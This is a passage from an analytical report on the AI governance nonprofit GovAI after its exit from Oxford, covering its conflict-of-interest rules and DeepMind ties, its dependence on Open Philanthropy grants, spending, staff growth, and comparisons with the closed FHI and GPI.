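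The new organisation also had to write its own conflict-of-interest rules, because Oxford's no longer applied to it. The university's *Conflict of Interest Policy* covers staff, students and research visitors. It requires them to avoid any activity that creates a conflict they cannot manage, and the university monitors compliance. Garfinkel remained subject to the policy while he kept his FHI post.

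### The objection under the announcement

In June 2021, GovAI planned for Dafoe to co-lead the nonprofit. A forum user, ofer, objected in a comment thread under the announcement, *Will GovAI in its new form continue to deal with the topic*. The comment quoted questions from GovAI's own research agenda about what legal tools a state could use to control AI companies and how the companies might respond. Many such measures could affect Alphabet's share price. ofer argued that a co-leader employed by DeepMind would therefore have a severe conflict of interest in anything GovAI did, or avoided doing, about regulation.

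Anderljung replied that GovAI would keep studying regulation. He described its policy work so far as conservative with a small c, because it had rarely taken a position on whether there should be more regulation or praised particular companies. GovAI had not yet decided how to manage conflicts of interest, but he expected it to have a board with no majority from any one of industry, policy or academia. Dafoe would share the leadership with others. Anyone with a clear conflict would withdraw from the relevant decision, for example if GovAI published a ranking of AI companies by how responsible they were.

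Recusal would work well for such a ranking, because everyone could see that DeepMind was in it and that Dafoe should stay out. It would do little if nobody proposed the ranking for fear of embarrassing him, a problem ofer had raised by mentioning what GovAI might avoid. Anderljung's point about caution is also only partly reassuring. A group that rarely judges companies has fewer conflicts to manage, but a group afraid of offending its founder's employer would also rarely judge companies.

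The original comment wrongly claimed that Alphabet was legally obliged to try to maximise its share price. Ninety minutes later ofer crossed out the word "legally", and in January 2022 retracted the whole claim as "somewhere between inaccurate and wrong". The main argument still holds, because it requires only that a company has a financial interest in regulation and that an employee has reasons to care about the company. In the same comment, ofer quoted Alphabet guidelines that require senior vice presidents to own at least $6 million of its stock. That rule would not have applied to Dafoe, who was to head a team, but it did apply to executives far above him.

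### From planned co-leader to affiliate

By its relaunch in October 2021, GovAI had dropped the planned co-leadership and made Garfinkel acting director and Dafoe president. GovAI did not explain the change. The objection may have contributed, but so may the demands of Dafoe's new job.

This reduced the conflict more than a recusal rule could have, because the person with the final say no longer worked for an AI company. Dafoe still had considerable influence. He later chaired the advisory board, whose nonbinding recommendations GovAI had committed to following. Garfinkel had also spent five years in groups that Dafoe founded, and presumably already knew his views on most subjects.

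Dafoe was still president in May 2024, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* (2024), so a DeepMind employee held the title for at least two and a half years. He left the board when it acquired legal powers. GovAI's *Team* page now lists him as one of 26 affiliates, four of whom work at Google DeepMind. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has described him as a GovAI board member, but this is probably out of date, since a copy of his website that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 calls him GovAI's former president and mentions no board seat.

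### What GovAI put in writing

GovAI published its first conflict-of-interest policy at the relaunch, and Anderljung invited ofer in particular to comment on it. GovAI named its three funders in the policy and wrote that it did "not currently accept funding from private companies". It also promised to refuse any donation it believed might compromise the independence or accuracy of its work.

The critic, ofer, welcomed this but wanted firmer commitments. If GovAI might accept company money later, the prospect alone could influence its judgement now. It was unclear whether "private" included publicly traded companies such as Alphabet. And the people deciding whether a gift was compromising would also be the ones tempted to take it. Ofer suggested requiring the whole board to approve money from any source outside effective altruism, which would not have changed GovAI's dependence on Open Philanthropy.

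GovAI later rewrote the policy. In the version that is still public, GovAI replaced "private companies" with "for-profit organisations", which settles the question about listed companies, but kept the word "currently". It also replaced "funding" with "donations", so the sentence no longer literally covers fees for research or advice. This may just be loose drafting, since *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists no company among GovAI's funders.

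The rewritten policy has two levels of recusal. GovAI asks team members and affiliates to withdraw from a decision if they have a moderate or strong conflict of interest. If the conflict is strong, they should also avoid giving opinions or other input that could bias the decision. The stricter level is useful for a founder, whose advice might settle a question even if he took no part in the final decision. However, GovAI does not define "moderate" or "strong" or say who decides which one applies.

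It is unclear which conflict-of-interest policy GovAI now has in force. The public version still describes GovAI as temporarily sponsored by Effective Ventures, an arrangement that ended in November 2024, and places it under trustees who no longer have authority over it. GovAI may well have a newer internal policy. Some charities go further and ask directors to confirm the rules regularly. In one small American charity's tax return, which Siviq reproduces, the board reports that its members sign a yearly statement that they have read and understood the policy.

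The page had been out of date once before. After GovAI published its report on 2021, ofer pointed out that the policy might not list all its funders, and asked about one of the donors in the report. GovAI removed the name, saying that the donor wished to remain anonymous and was a nonprofit whose money came from outside the AI industry. In 2023 GovAI again received a large donation from an anonymous source. Anonymity is common in philanthropy, but outsiders then have to take GovAI's word that the money is independent.

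Other organisations draw the line in different places:

- Encode's *Donate* page rules out money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at leading AI companies, though this advocacy group does accept gifts from those companies' ordinary employees.
- The Partnership on AI, which technology companies helped to found, takes corporate money but treats its main corporate funding as general support, according to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*.
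- Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, accepts private-sector donations and names everyone who gives more than £25,000 a year, as Full Fact's *Donation refusal policy* explains.

GovAI's rule is stricter than the Partnership's on company money but looser than Encode's on executives, because an AI company's chief executive could give as an individual unless GovAI judged that the gift would compromise its work. GovAI also discloses less about its donors than Full Fact does.

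### Who advised GovAI and who controls it

Four of the five members of the first advisory board had a formal position at an AI company or at GovAI's largest funder. Dafoe worked for DeepMind, and Cotra worked for the funder, Open Philanthropy. Toner, a policy researcher at CSET, and McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, were directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. They left that board in November 2023, after it dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned. The fifth member, Ord, was at FHI.

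The board met Anderljung's aim if members are counted by main occupation, since at most two of the five came from industry. But three had formal roles at AI developers, and the aim seemed meant to prevent that kind of majority. The conflict was probably milder for Toner and McCauley than for Dafoe, because OpenAI's directors owed their duty to its charitable mission rather than to investors. Even so, most of the advisers would have had reason to recuse themselves if GovAI had published the ranking in Anderljung's example.

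Unlike these advisers, a board of directors can dismiss the executive director or reject a budget. GovAI had no board of its own during the sponsorship.

In 2025 the legal board consisted of Ding, McCauley, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Ord and Toner, according to GovAI. GovAI's team page no longer lists Ord as a director, which leaves four. GovAI does not list a job at an AI company for any of them. Four of the five in 2025 worked at universities, counting Toner, whose think tank is part of Georgetown University. The board therefore had the academic majority that Anderljung had hoped to avoid. This does little harm with regard to DeepMind, but it suggests that the 2021 aim never became a rule, and the rewritten policy does not include it.

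The board's remaining link to an AI company is in the past. Toner and McCauley took part in the attempt to remove Altman, so a reader might suspect them of being too hard on OpenAI rather than too soft. The policy applies to any conflict of interest, so it could cover this too, but only if somebody recognised an old dispute as a conflict.

### A paper with company co-authors

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) is a good test of these safeguards. Anderljung was its first author, and the other 23 included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. *Frontier AI Regulation* called industry self-regulation an important first step, but argued that governments would have to help create safety standards and make companies comply. It also considered requiring developers of the most capable models to hold a licence. According to GovAI, witnesses cited the paper in testimony to both houses of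 the US Congress.

The ban on company donations did not apply to this paper because the companies contributed employees' time rather than money. The recusal rule should have been more relevant. Miles Brundage, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe worked at OpenAI, and GovAI had listed all three as affiliates at the relaunch. An OpenAI employee surely has at least a moderate conflict over whether governments should license OpenAI. Under the policy, employees with a strong conflict are asked to withhold opinions, which a co-author can hardly do. To allow this co-authorship, GovAI would have to treat writing a paper as something other than a decision or class these conflicts as less than strong, and the policy does not specify which.

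Disclosure worked better, since the paper gives its authors' affiliations. GovAI's own lists are less consistent. Its *Annual Report 2020* put "DeepMind" in brackets after the names of the company's co-authors on *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, but its report for 2023 lists the *Frontier AI Regulation* authors without their employers. GovAI wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* with DeepMind staff while it was still at Oxford, so such collaboration did not begin with the move.

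The paper's conclusions are weak evidence for or against company influence. Licensing would restrict the co-authors' employers, which is some evidence against such influence. But it would also burden smaller competitors, so a leading company might support it out of self-interest. Company researchers have practical knowledge of how developers train and test models, and excluding them could have made the proposal less useful. That is a reasonable argument for including them, but it does not appear in GovAI's policy.

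A later study, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), comes closer to the ranking Anderljung had imagined. In it, five GovAI researchers examined AI companies' safety policies and raised concerns about approaches that let a company weaken its safeguards because a competitor has released a model. None of the authors was a company employee. But GovAI also advised companies on designing their safety frameworks that year, so its researchers could be assessing documents that their colleagues had helped improve. Recusal is a poor remedy because the whole organisation has the conflict.

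### How a breach would show

Outsiders could easily spot some breaches. An AI company might appear among GovAI's donors, or an AI company's employee might join the legal board without an explanation of how GovAI would handle the conflict. A paper about a company might omit that an author worked there.

The failure ofer feared would be harder to see, because it would consist of research GovAI did not do. Its list of publications allows a rough check. Before the move, O'Keefe had written about how national security might affect antitrust decisions in AI, an awkward subject for Alphabet. In 2023 GovAI listed a paper by Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek on market concentration in the AI industry, along with several on regulation. So GovAI did not abandon these subjects while Dafoe was president. The list does not show whether someone softened a paragraph or talked a colleague out of a project.

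Future jobs can create a conflict too. Two senior staff members, Anne le Roux and Emma Bluemke, left GovAI for Anthropic, another leading AI developer. Neither move was a breach, and both women worked mainly on operations or research management. It would be more worrying if a researcher published a favourable assessment of a company and joined it soon afterwards. The public policy has no rule on job negotiations and no waiting period.

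A public register of interests would make checking easier. ARIA (2026), a British government research funder, publishes one for its board and programme directors and records when someone has nothing to declare. GovAI could add a log of recusals, so readers could see whether an affiliate at Google DeepMind had stayed out of decisions about a paper on Google. Without such records, evidence of a hidden breach would most likely come from a leak or a researcher who had resigned.

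## Paying for the organisation after the move

GovAI raised $3.8 million in 2021 to pay for its first years outside Oxford. In its report on that year, it thanked five funders: Open Philanthropy, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaking foundation called the Center for Emerging Risk Research, and the anonymous nonprofit whose name GovAI had at first published by mistake. Tallinn gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes many of his donations. The nonprofit gave through Effective Giving, which advises wealthy donors.

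GovAI did not say how much each funder gave, but the amounts can be roughly estimated from other records. Open Philanthropy awarded it $2,537,600 in December 2021, two-thirds of the total. According to the EA Forum, by July 2022 GovAI had also received over $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and over $170,000 from EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, both through funding rounds in 2021. These three sources therefore supplied about $3.3 million, and the other two probably gave the remaining half a million between them.

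GovAI relaunched in October, at least a month before the date on its largest grant. Open Philanthropy may well have promised the money informally by then. If it had not, GovAI left Oxford with only about a third of its budget secured. If Open Philanthropy had then refused in December, GovAI would have had to look for another large donor while paying salaries out of roughly $1.3 million.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

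Information on most of the grants below comes from Open Philanthropy's database. Information on the last comes from Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025). Good Ventures is a foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, so the two often list the same grant.

| Date | Amount | Term, where stated | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $450,000 | | General support, before the exit |
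| December 2021 | $2,537,600 | Two years | Building the field |
| 2022 or 2023 | $50,532 | | Workshop on compute strategy |
| 2022 or 2023 | $19,200 | | Research assistant |
| May 2023 | $3,000,000 | | General support |
| October 2024 (probably) | $2,500,000 | | General support |
| November 2024 | $600,000 | | General support |
| November 2024 | $400,000 | Two years | General support |
| February 2025 | $2,995,207 | | General support, in two grants |
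| February 2025 | $441,613 | | Building the field |
| May 2025 | Not stated | | Not stated |
| June 2025 | $2,800,000 | | General support |

Open Philanthropy listed the 2023 grant as $1.5 million after an update in March 2024, while Good Ventures lists it as $3 million after another update that July. Both describe the grant as following the December 2021 award, so the figures refer to one grant that doubled, and adding them would overstate the total by $1.5 million. Good Ventures explains that the larger sum for February 2025 combines two grants.

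Some of the dates are inferences. When Open Philanthropy described the $400,000 award of November 2024, it mentioned support from that October, and the $2.5 million grant is the only one on the list that fits. The two small project grants have no date, but the database seems to list grants from newest to oldest, which would put them between December 2021 and May 2023. They probably came after July 2022, because the 2020 and 2021 grants alone match the "nearly $3 million" that the EA Forum gave as Open Philanthropy's total at that point.

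Excluding the 2020 grant, the awards since the exit total $15,344,152: $12,295,207 for general support, $2,979,213 for field-building and $69,732 for two small projects. This total omits whatever Open Philanthropy gave in May 2025, which Good Ventures mentions without an amount. GovAI also thanked the same funder, under its new name of Coefficient Giving, for its support in 2025 but gave no figures, so any award after June 2025 would be additional.

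About 80% of the known total is general support. The December 2021 award was for field-building, so GovAI had less freedom over its spending at the start. Open Philanthropy switched to general support in 2023, once it could judge the new organisation's record.

In 2020, before GovAI left Oxford, Open Philanthropy funded some of its work without sending the money through the university. It gave $450,000 through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an American charity that supports university research groups, to pay for visits by two senior researchers and a postdoc. The money did not become Oxford's income, so it presumably avoided the Faculty's grant procedures. A centre that mainly needs to pay for visitors, contractors or events might be able to use this arrangement and keep its university affiliation. It would be a poor way to build a permanent staff, because the university would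 still have to appoint them.

Grants became much more frequent after GovAI left Oxford. Open Philanthropy made at least eight awards to GovAI between October 2024 and June 2025, counting the February pair separately, whereas it had supported FHI mainly through one large three-year award. Smaller, more frequent awards let a funder adjust its support as an organisation grows, although each one presumably takes staff time to request and report on.

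Open Philanthropy has not explained the cluster of grants. GovAI was moving from its sponsor to its own American and British entities at the time, and in some pairs, one grant may have gone to each entity. GovAI was also growing faster than a budget written in early 2024 would likely have assumed.

### Spending, reserves and Open Philanthropy's share

GovAI's annual reports are more informative about spending than about income. For 2023, GovAI stated how much it had drawn from donations, including earlier commitments. It gave no comparable figure in the two later reports, and it did not state its reserves in any of the three. The best evidence on reserves is the fund that its former sponsor held for it, which is recorded in Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024) and the accounts for neighbouring years.

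| Year | Donations drawn on | Spending | Held by the sponsor at mid-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | No figure | No figure | £2.15 million |
| 2023 | $4.2 million | $3.9 million | £1.23 million |
| 2024 | No figure | $6.07 million | £1.13 million |
| 2025 | No figure | $11.9 million | Nothing, after the exit |

GovAI covered part of its spending with money from its initial fundraising. Its fund shrank by more than £900,000 in the year to June 2023, even though the May 2023 grant fell within that period. The grant was smaller then, and the sponsor may not have recorded all of it at once. The fund shrank by only about £100,000 the following year.

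The £1.13 million GovAI had left in June 2024 would have covered between five and six months at that year's rate of spending, but only about six weeks at the rate it reached in 2025. To hold six months' spending in reserve, GovAI would have needed about $2 million in 2023 and about $6 million in 2025, so it would have had to put aside another $4 million while also paying for its expansion.

Open Philanthropy's awards to GovAI from November 2024 to June 2025 come to $7.2 million without the missing May grant, or a little over seven months of GovAI's 2025 spending. The rest of that year's costs had to come from the May grant, money GovAI already held, or other donors. It is unclear which, but GovAI's Form 990, the public tax return on which American charities report their revenue, expenses and net assets, should settle the question.

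Open Philanthropy's share can only be estimated, by comparing its awards with GovAI's spending. It awarded $12.7 million from May 2023 to June 2025, again excluding the May 2025 grant. These known awards equal 58% of the $21.9 million GovAI spent in calendar years 2023 to 2025. Counting the part of the December 2021 grant that paid for 2023 would raise the share, while excluding any 2025 money meant for 2026 would lower it.

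An estimate of around 60% is consistent with what GovAI expected in spring 2024, when it wrote that it was about to secure a commitment from Open Philanthropy that would cover most of its expenses for the next two years, including room for growth. The estimate is somewhat below the two-thirds that Open Philanthropy provided in 2021. But a May 2025 grant of just under $2 million would be enough to make up the difference, so these figures do not show that GovAI has become less dependent on Open Philanthropy.

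The other donors whose amounts are public gave far less. The Survival and Flourishing Fund awarded GovAI $116,000 in the first half of 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)*, and the money again came from Tallinn. Small donors gave a little over $100,000 that year. Each of these sums was about 3% of what GovAI spent. The Waking Up Foundation, the Fickel Family Foundation and an anonymous donor made larger gifts, but GovAI did not disclose the amounts.

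### Overhead costs and the loss of Oxford's backing

GovAI's grants stopped passing through the Faculty when it left Oxford, so it no longer needs the Faculty's agreement to accept a funder's money. This may be the largest financial benefit of leaving, though it doesn't appear in any accounts.

GovAI had also expected administration to cost much less outside the university, but its own figures are not enough to show whether it did. Overheads took 28% of its spending in 2023, which does not sound especially low. A fair comparison would also need Oxford's charges on GovAI's earlier grants and the value of any offices and services the university provided without a separate bill.

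Later figures are hard to compare because GovAI changed its categories. For 2023 it combined staff and contractors and reported overheads separately. For 2024 it had no overheads category and reported about 60% of spending on staff, 17% on operations such as events and travel, 13% on contract services and 10% on facilities. Staff and contractors together rose from 64% of spending in 2023 to about 73% in 2024.

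This apparent saving may largely reflect a change in how costs were labelled, because GovAI's own staff were taking over the sponsor's work. A sponsor's fee for running payroll probably counted as an overhead, whereas the salary of an employee who runs payroll is a staff cost. The share of spending on "overheads" can therefore fall when a charity leaves its sponsor, even if administration costs as much as before.

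GovAI's total spending grew by 96% in 2025, while its full-time staff grew by about a third, from 30 to 40. According to GovAI, staff costs were still about 60% of spending, or $7.1 million, including payments to a much larger group of fellows. Spending on facilities and equipment rose from roughly $600,000 to $2.4 million, about 20% of the total, because GovAI had moved into central London and paid to fit out the new office.

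The fit-out was a one-off cost, so GovAI's 2025 spending was higher than what it needs each year at that size. But it planned to open a Washington office and hire more researchers in 2026, so its total spending probably did not fall. Rent would also be harder to cut than fellowships if a large grant did not arrive, because GovAI could cancel the next group of fellows within months but might be tied to a lease for years.

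Once independent, GovAI also had to take over the financial work that Oxford and then the sponsor had handled. It spent much of 2025 setting up its own financial operations and completed its first audit, which covered the 2024 accounts. Large funders often want audited accounts, so a new organisation has to pay for an audit even if it has only a few donors.

Oxford had also offered some protection against gaps in funding. A university with many sources of income can keep paying a researcher for a few months if a renewal is late, although it isn't obliged to, and the Faculty had shown little sign of wanting to do this for FHI. A small charity has to cover such gaps from its own reserves. GovAI also lost access to some public research grants that are open only to universities and similar bodies. This probably mattered less to its budget than it would have to an ordinary department's, because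 philanthropists were already paying for most of its work.

Open Philanthropy has also given the University of Oxford $5,423,018 for its AI governance initiative, more than any single award on GovAI's list. It was evidently still willing to fund AI governance research inside the university, at least in a different department from the one that had housed FHI. A centre in dispute with its host should therefore not assume that a supportive funder wants it to leave.

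### Depending on one funder

GovAI itself has made the clearest public argument for relying less on Open Philanthropy. In its report for 2023, it wrote that it had relied on a few main funders who gave multi-year support, and that a wider range of donors was important for its resilience. It expected to hire a full-time fundraiser in 2024. A year later, it repeated the aim but expected to make the hire in 2025.

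GovAI names no fundraiser among the new operations staff in its report for 2025, and its financial plans for 2026 do not mention diversification. It may have hired one under another title, since it now directs prospective donors to a "development" address, the usual charity term for fundraising. The list of named donors has not grown, however. GovAI thanked five funders in 2021. In its report for 2024 it named four and mentioned several anonymous donors. For 2025 it named three: Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. It also thanked people who gave through the online platforms Every.org and Giving What We Can.

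Open Philanthropy is the only funder GovAI named in each of its reports on 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025. GovAI's funding may also be less varied than it looks, because the Long-Term Future Fund, Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund share Open Philanthropy's interest in catastrophic risks and are likely to respond to the same arguments and bad news. If Open Philanthropy concluded that AI governance research was no longer worth supporting, some of the others might well agree. A government contract or a foundation interested in employment would protect GovAI against this better than another donor from this group.

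The simplest reason for concern is the amount GovAI could lose. If its main funder withdrew, it would have to replace roughly $7 million a year, which is about 60% of its 2025 spending and about 60 times the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 award. The collapse of FTX in 2022 showed how suddenly a large donor can disappear. GovAI avoided such a loss then because its own main funder was unaffected.

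A cut could come without warning, but some signs would probably appear first. The funder might offer grants for named projects instead of general support, or shorten the terms of its grants. GovAI might delay its Washington office, or offer researchers one-year contracts where it used to offer permanent ones. The known awards up to June 2025 suggested continued support, since Open Philanthropy had doubled one general grant after making it and followed it with several more.

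This record is the main argument for staying with one large funder. An organisation with a patient donor can plan for several years and spend its time on research. If it raised the same $12 million from 40 donors, it would have 40 relationships to maintain, and many donors would want to choose a project. GovAI has acknowledged that finding new foundations and individuals to fund it is difficult. It could also spend general support on things donors rarely volunteer to fund, such as replacing its sponsor's administrative services.

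Dependence on Open Philanthropy could affect GovAI's research as well as its solvency. The worry ofer had raised about DeepMind, that GovAI might avoid awkward subjects, applied equally to Open Philanthropy, which provided most of GovAI's funding. Open Philanthropy has its own views about which risks from AI matter most and which policies would help, and GovAI's staff would know those views even if it never gave them instructions.

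This was a bigger concern until 2024, while Cotra and Zabel of Open Philanthropy still had roles at GovAI and its sponsor. Since Cotra left, GovAI has not described any member of its legal board as an employee of its largest funder. That is an improvement, though the directors still have to approve a budget that depends on the funder's goodwill.

GovAI's publications offer limited evidence about its funders' influence on its research. None of the titles it lists for 2021, 2023 or 2025 appears to assess philanthropic funding of AI governance, a subject on which it would have inside knowledge and an obvious reason for caution. But few research groups study their own donors, so the absence is only weak evidence of influence. In 2025 GovAI used its largely unrestricted money to compare the cost of data centres in America and the United Arab Emirates and to measure how much AI tools speed up legal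 work. Neither topic is an obvious priority for a grant programme on potential risks from advanced AI, which suggests that Open Philanthropy left GovAI considerable freedom to choose its research.

Open Philanthropy's process for setting grants may also offer some protection. For the 2020 award, a committee of reviewers judged the proposal and Open Philanthropy combined their judgements to set the amount, so no single programme officer decided the size of the grant. It is unclear whether later grants went through a similar process.

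In 2021, relying on Open Philanthropy was probably the right choice. GovAI needed money within months, and few other funders knew the field well enough to give millions to an organisation without a track record. By 2025 the case for relying on it was weaker, because GovAI had a record to show other donors and much more to lose, with 40 staff and a London office to pay for. A funder in Open Philanthropy's position could reduce the risk by promising a final grant of perhaps a year's support if it decided to withdraw. A reserve of the same size would protect GovAI against the loss of any donor, but GovAI would have to save about $12 million at 2025 prices.

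## Hiring and starting programmes faster

GovAI has claimed since 2021 that leaving Oxford made it more flexible, particularly in hiring and designing programmes. Its annual reports include staff numbers and fellowship places, as well as plans that readers can compare with the following year's results. They do not include the time taken to fill a post, which would be the most direct test of the claim.

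### Staff and fellows since 2021

| Year | Staff at year's end | Seasonal fellows | Fellowship applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Core team of 10 (October) | No figure | Fewer than 100 |
| 2022 | No figure | 12 | No figure |
| 2023 | About 20 | 24 | 670 |
| 2024 | 30 | 36 | 9,700 |
| 2025 | 40 | 74 or 81 | 18,000 |

GovAI grew slowly at first. The core team it announced at its relaunch was about as large as the Oxford group had been a year earlier. Dafoe and Garfinkel both had jobs elsewhere, so the nonprofit probably employed fewer than ten people. GovAI took a little over two years to reach 20 full-time staff, then added ten people in 2024 and ten more in 2025. With 40 people, it was as large as all of FHI had been at its peak. The research team grew from 11 to 17 in 2025, and GovAI expected six more staff to join in January 2026.

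GovAI's staff totals since 2023 include visiting posts. In 2025 it supported 15 Research Scholars, who hold one-year positions, so perhaps a third of its staff were temporary. GovAI no longer has FHI's reason for using short contracts, but it still hires many researchers for a year and then keeps some of them. Three former scholars moved into more permanent jobs in 2025.

The Seasonal Fellowships grew faster than the staff. Fellows spend three months on a supervised research project while learning about the field and meeting people who work in it. The programme was once a group of four with very little structure. For 2025, Garfinkel's introduction to the annual report gives 74 fellows, but the chapter on talent gives 81. The larger number fits the 125% increase GovAI reports, and GovAI does not explain the smaller one. Both exceed its plan to host more than 60 fellows that year.

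Applications grew faster still. GovAI wrote in its report for 2024 that they had risen more than a hundredfold in three years, which implies fewer than 100 applications in 2021. It had places for about one in 28 applicants in 2023 and fewer than one in 200 in 2025. The limit on the programme was probably supervision, which GovAI had already said it would need to find outside its own staff for larger cohorts.

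### From plan to first cohort

GovAI's quickest well-documented launch was its Washington fellowship. In early 2025 it published a plan for a version of the fellowship aimed at people who wanted careers in American AI policy. It hired a coordinator in April and welcomed the first fellows in October, less than ten months after publishing the plan.

GovAI took about a year to move from Oxford to London. In May 2024 it was preparing to look for larger premises, and in April 2025 it moved to King's Cross, slightly ahead of schedule. A centre belonging to an Oxford faculty could hardly have made that move.

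Other plans took longer. GovAI piloted an eight-week course for current and future American policy staff in early 2023 and expected to run a revised version in 2024. The revised course, which lasted twelve weeks, ran in 2025, and 16 people completed it. GovAI spent much of 2024 leaving its fiscal sponsor, which may explain the delay. It also planned a Senior Visiting Fellowship for 2025 to help established professionals enter the field, but the report for that year does not mention the fellowship.

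Oxford was not always slow to start programmes. GovAI's own fellowship began there. In 2018, according to Sandberg, FHI launched both a scholarship scheme for doctoral students and its Research Scholars Programme, though the freeze later kept most new scholars out. GovAI's scholars programme has a similar purpose and almost the same name. It supported 14 people in 2024 and 15 in 2025, and GovAI planned for 18 to 20 in 2026. This is probably the closest comparison available between the two organisations, and it suggests that GovAI gained a great deal by escaping the freeze, though it is weaker evidence about Oxford in normal times.

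### What became of the 2021 plans

At its relaunch, GovAI promised some new activities and said it might try others. The table compares these plans with its reports on 2023, 2024 and 2025.

| Plan in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Continue the fellowships | Kept, and greatly expanded |
| Explore more policy advice | Kept, and greatly expanded |
| Hold an annual conference from autumn 2022 | No annual conference in the later reports; one specialised conference in 2024 |
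| Award student research prizes from 2022 | No prizes in the later reports |
| Possibly make grants | No grantmaking programme in the later reports |
| Possibly offer scholarships | Perhaps became the one-year Research Scholar posts |

The fellowships continued without a break. GovAI advertised the next summer's programme at the relaunch, and its *Summer Fellowship 2022 Wrap Up* (2022) describes fellows from many disciplines finishing their projects.

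Policy work also expanded quickly. Ten months after the relaunch, *Announcing the GovAI Policy Team* (Anderljung, 2022) described a new team that would mainly develop proposals for governments and AI companies. The team would do some advising and advocacy but rely heavily on others for that. GovAI later reorganised the team into more flexible groups, each working on a particular subject, and made Anderljung director of both policy and research.

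The conference is harder to assess because the later reports do not show whether the first one took place in 2022. In November 2024, GovAI organised a conference with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. About 100 people from companies, universities and civil society attended, and speakers presented 51 papers. But it covered only the safety frameworks that AI companies had promised at a summit in Seoul that year, whereas GovAI had wanted a regular conference for the whole field.

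GovAI had warned that it would experiment for about two years and might stop anything that did not seem useful enough, so dropping the prizes was consistent with its plan. Oxford was no longer the obstacle, but GovAI does not explain the decision in the later reports, so it is unclear whether it judged prizes to be a poor use of money or had nobody to run them.

### FHI after GovAI left

FHI had the same main funder as GovAI and moved into the same building, but it shrank. By June 2022, according to Ough, it had no more staff than in 2017. Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations roles there, left that month after a period of sometimes working 22 hours a day. The Faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator who worked a fraction of her hours. Sandberg adds that FHI lost the ability to update its own website that year.

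Some FHI staff spent the summer of 2022 travelling to the Bahamas, where Sam Bankman-Fried was planning large donations to projects concerned with the long-term future. The collapse of his company FTX that autumn ended those plans and damaged the reputation of groups associated with him.

In January 2023, Bostrom published an email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, because he had learned that a critic was about to release it. In it he wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. He apologised and repudiated the email. The university suspended him while it investigated, and told him in August that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. During the suspension he was not allowed to contact his colleagues. Former staff told Ough that the university would not discuss FHI's future with them, because that was a matter for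 the director.

To save the institute, FHI's senior staff considered joining one of Oxford's colleges, leaving the university as GovAI had done, and hiring a chief executive so that Bostrom could concentrate on research. Neither these ideas nor the talks with Physics succeeded.

In late 2023 the Faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, learned that the institute was closing in March 2024, when a university IT worker told him he would have to return his computer. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

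### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) is a useful second comparison because it belonged to the same Faculty but worked more like an ordinary academic centre. It was founded in January 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and another £2 million pledged by two private donors, according to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*. GPI studied how to do the most good, mainly through philosophy and economics, and later psychology. Like FHI, it was strongly interested in the distant future and extinction risks.

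The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) could evidently recruit people from other disciplines. Vivalt, whose research GPI lists under economics, explains in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she was taking leave from the University of Toronto to succeed the founding director, the philosopher Hilary Greaves. GPI says it also ran a pre-doctoral programme for young economists, and it lists 14 placements at universities including Stanford, MIT and Zurich.

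Vivalt's appointment is some evidence against Sandberg's view that senior appointments from outside philosophy were nearly impossible. But she kept her job in Toronto, so her appointment was probably easier to arrange than a permanent Oxford post would have been. It is also unclear whether the Faculty ever limited GPI's hiring as it limited FHI's.

GPI closed at the end of July 2025, about 15 months after FHI. On its farewell page, GPI reviewed seven years of papers, workshops and lectures and said that other researchers would continue some of its work, but it gave no reason for closing. The university may have decided to close it, its funders may have stopped supporting it, or its leaders may have thought that it had achieved its aims.

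If the Faculty closed GPI, even a conventional centre was insecure there, which would strengthen the case for GovAI leaving. If the money ran out, GPI's closure is not evidence about the Faculty and points more to the risk of GovAI's own dependence on one funder. Without a documented reason, the closure cannot count as a second example of what happened to FHI, but it does show that a more academic style did not guarantee a centre's survival.

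### How much of the growth came from leaving

GovAI grew as interest in AI governance surged. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Britain held the first global summit on AI safety in 2023. According to GovAI, policymakers' interest in AI grew tremendously that year. GovAI also had much more money, and its spending roughly tripled between 2023 and 2025.

GovAI's growth followed interest and money more closely than its exit from Oxford. It had been free of the university's hiring rules since 2021, but added only about ten people in its first two years, then about ten every year after that. The exit cannot explain this acceleration by itself, since GovAI was no freer to hire in 2024 than in 2022. Part of the delay may have come from building a new organisation, as GovAI had to find managers before it could hire many more researchers.

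FHI nevertheless shows why money and interest were not enough. It had millions of pounds in hand and had worked on AI risk for longer than almost anyone, yet it could not expand its staff. If GovAI had remained under the freeze, it might have negotiated some exceptions, but it is hard to imagine the Faculty granting 30 in four years. Like FHI, GovAI would probably have been unable to spend its grants or replace the people who left.

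FHI's staff had already shrunk to its 2017 size before FTX collapsed, before Bostrom's email became public and before ChatGPT appeared. Those events did not cause the initial decline, though they may explain why FHI never recovered.

FHI is an imperfect comparison because GovAI's departure contributed to FHI's shrinkage, so part of the difference between the two organisations came from staff moving from one to the other. The exit could have removed up to a quarter of FHI's people, although at least Garfinkel kept his post there. GovAI later hired Georg Arndt, a former FHI project manager, as its chief of staff.

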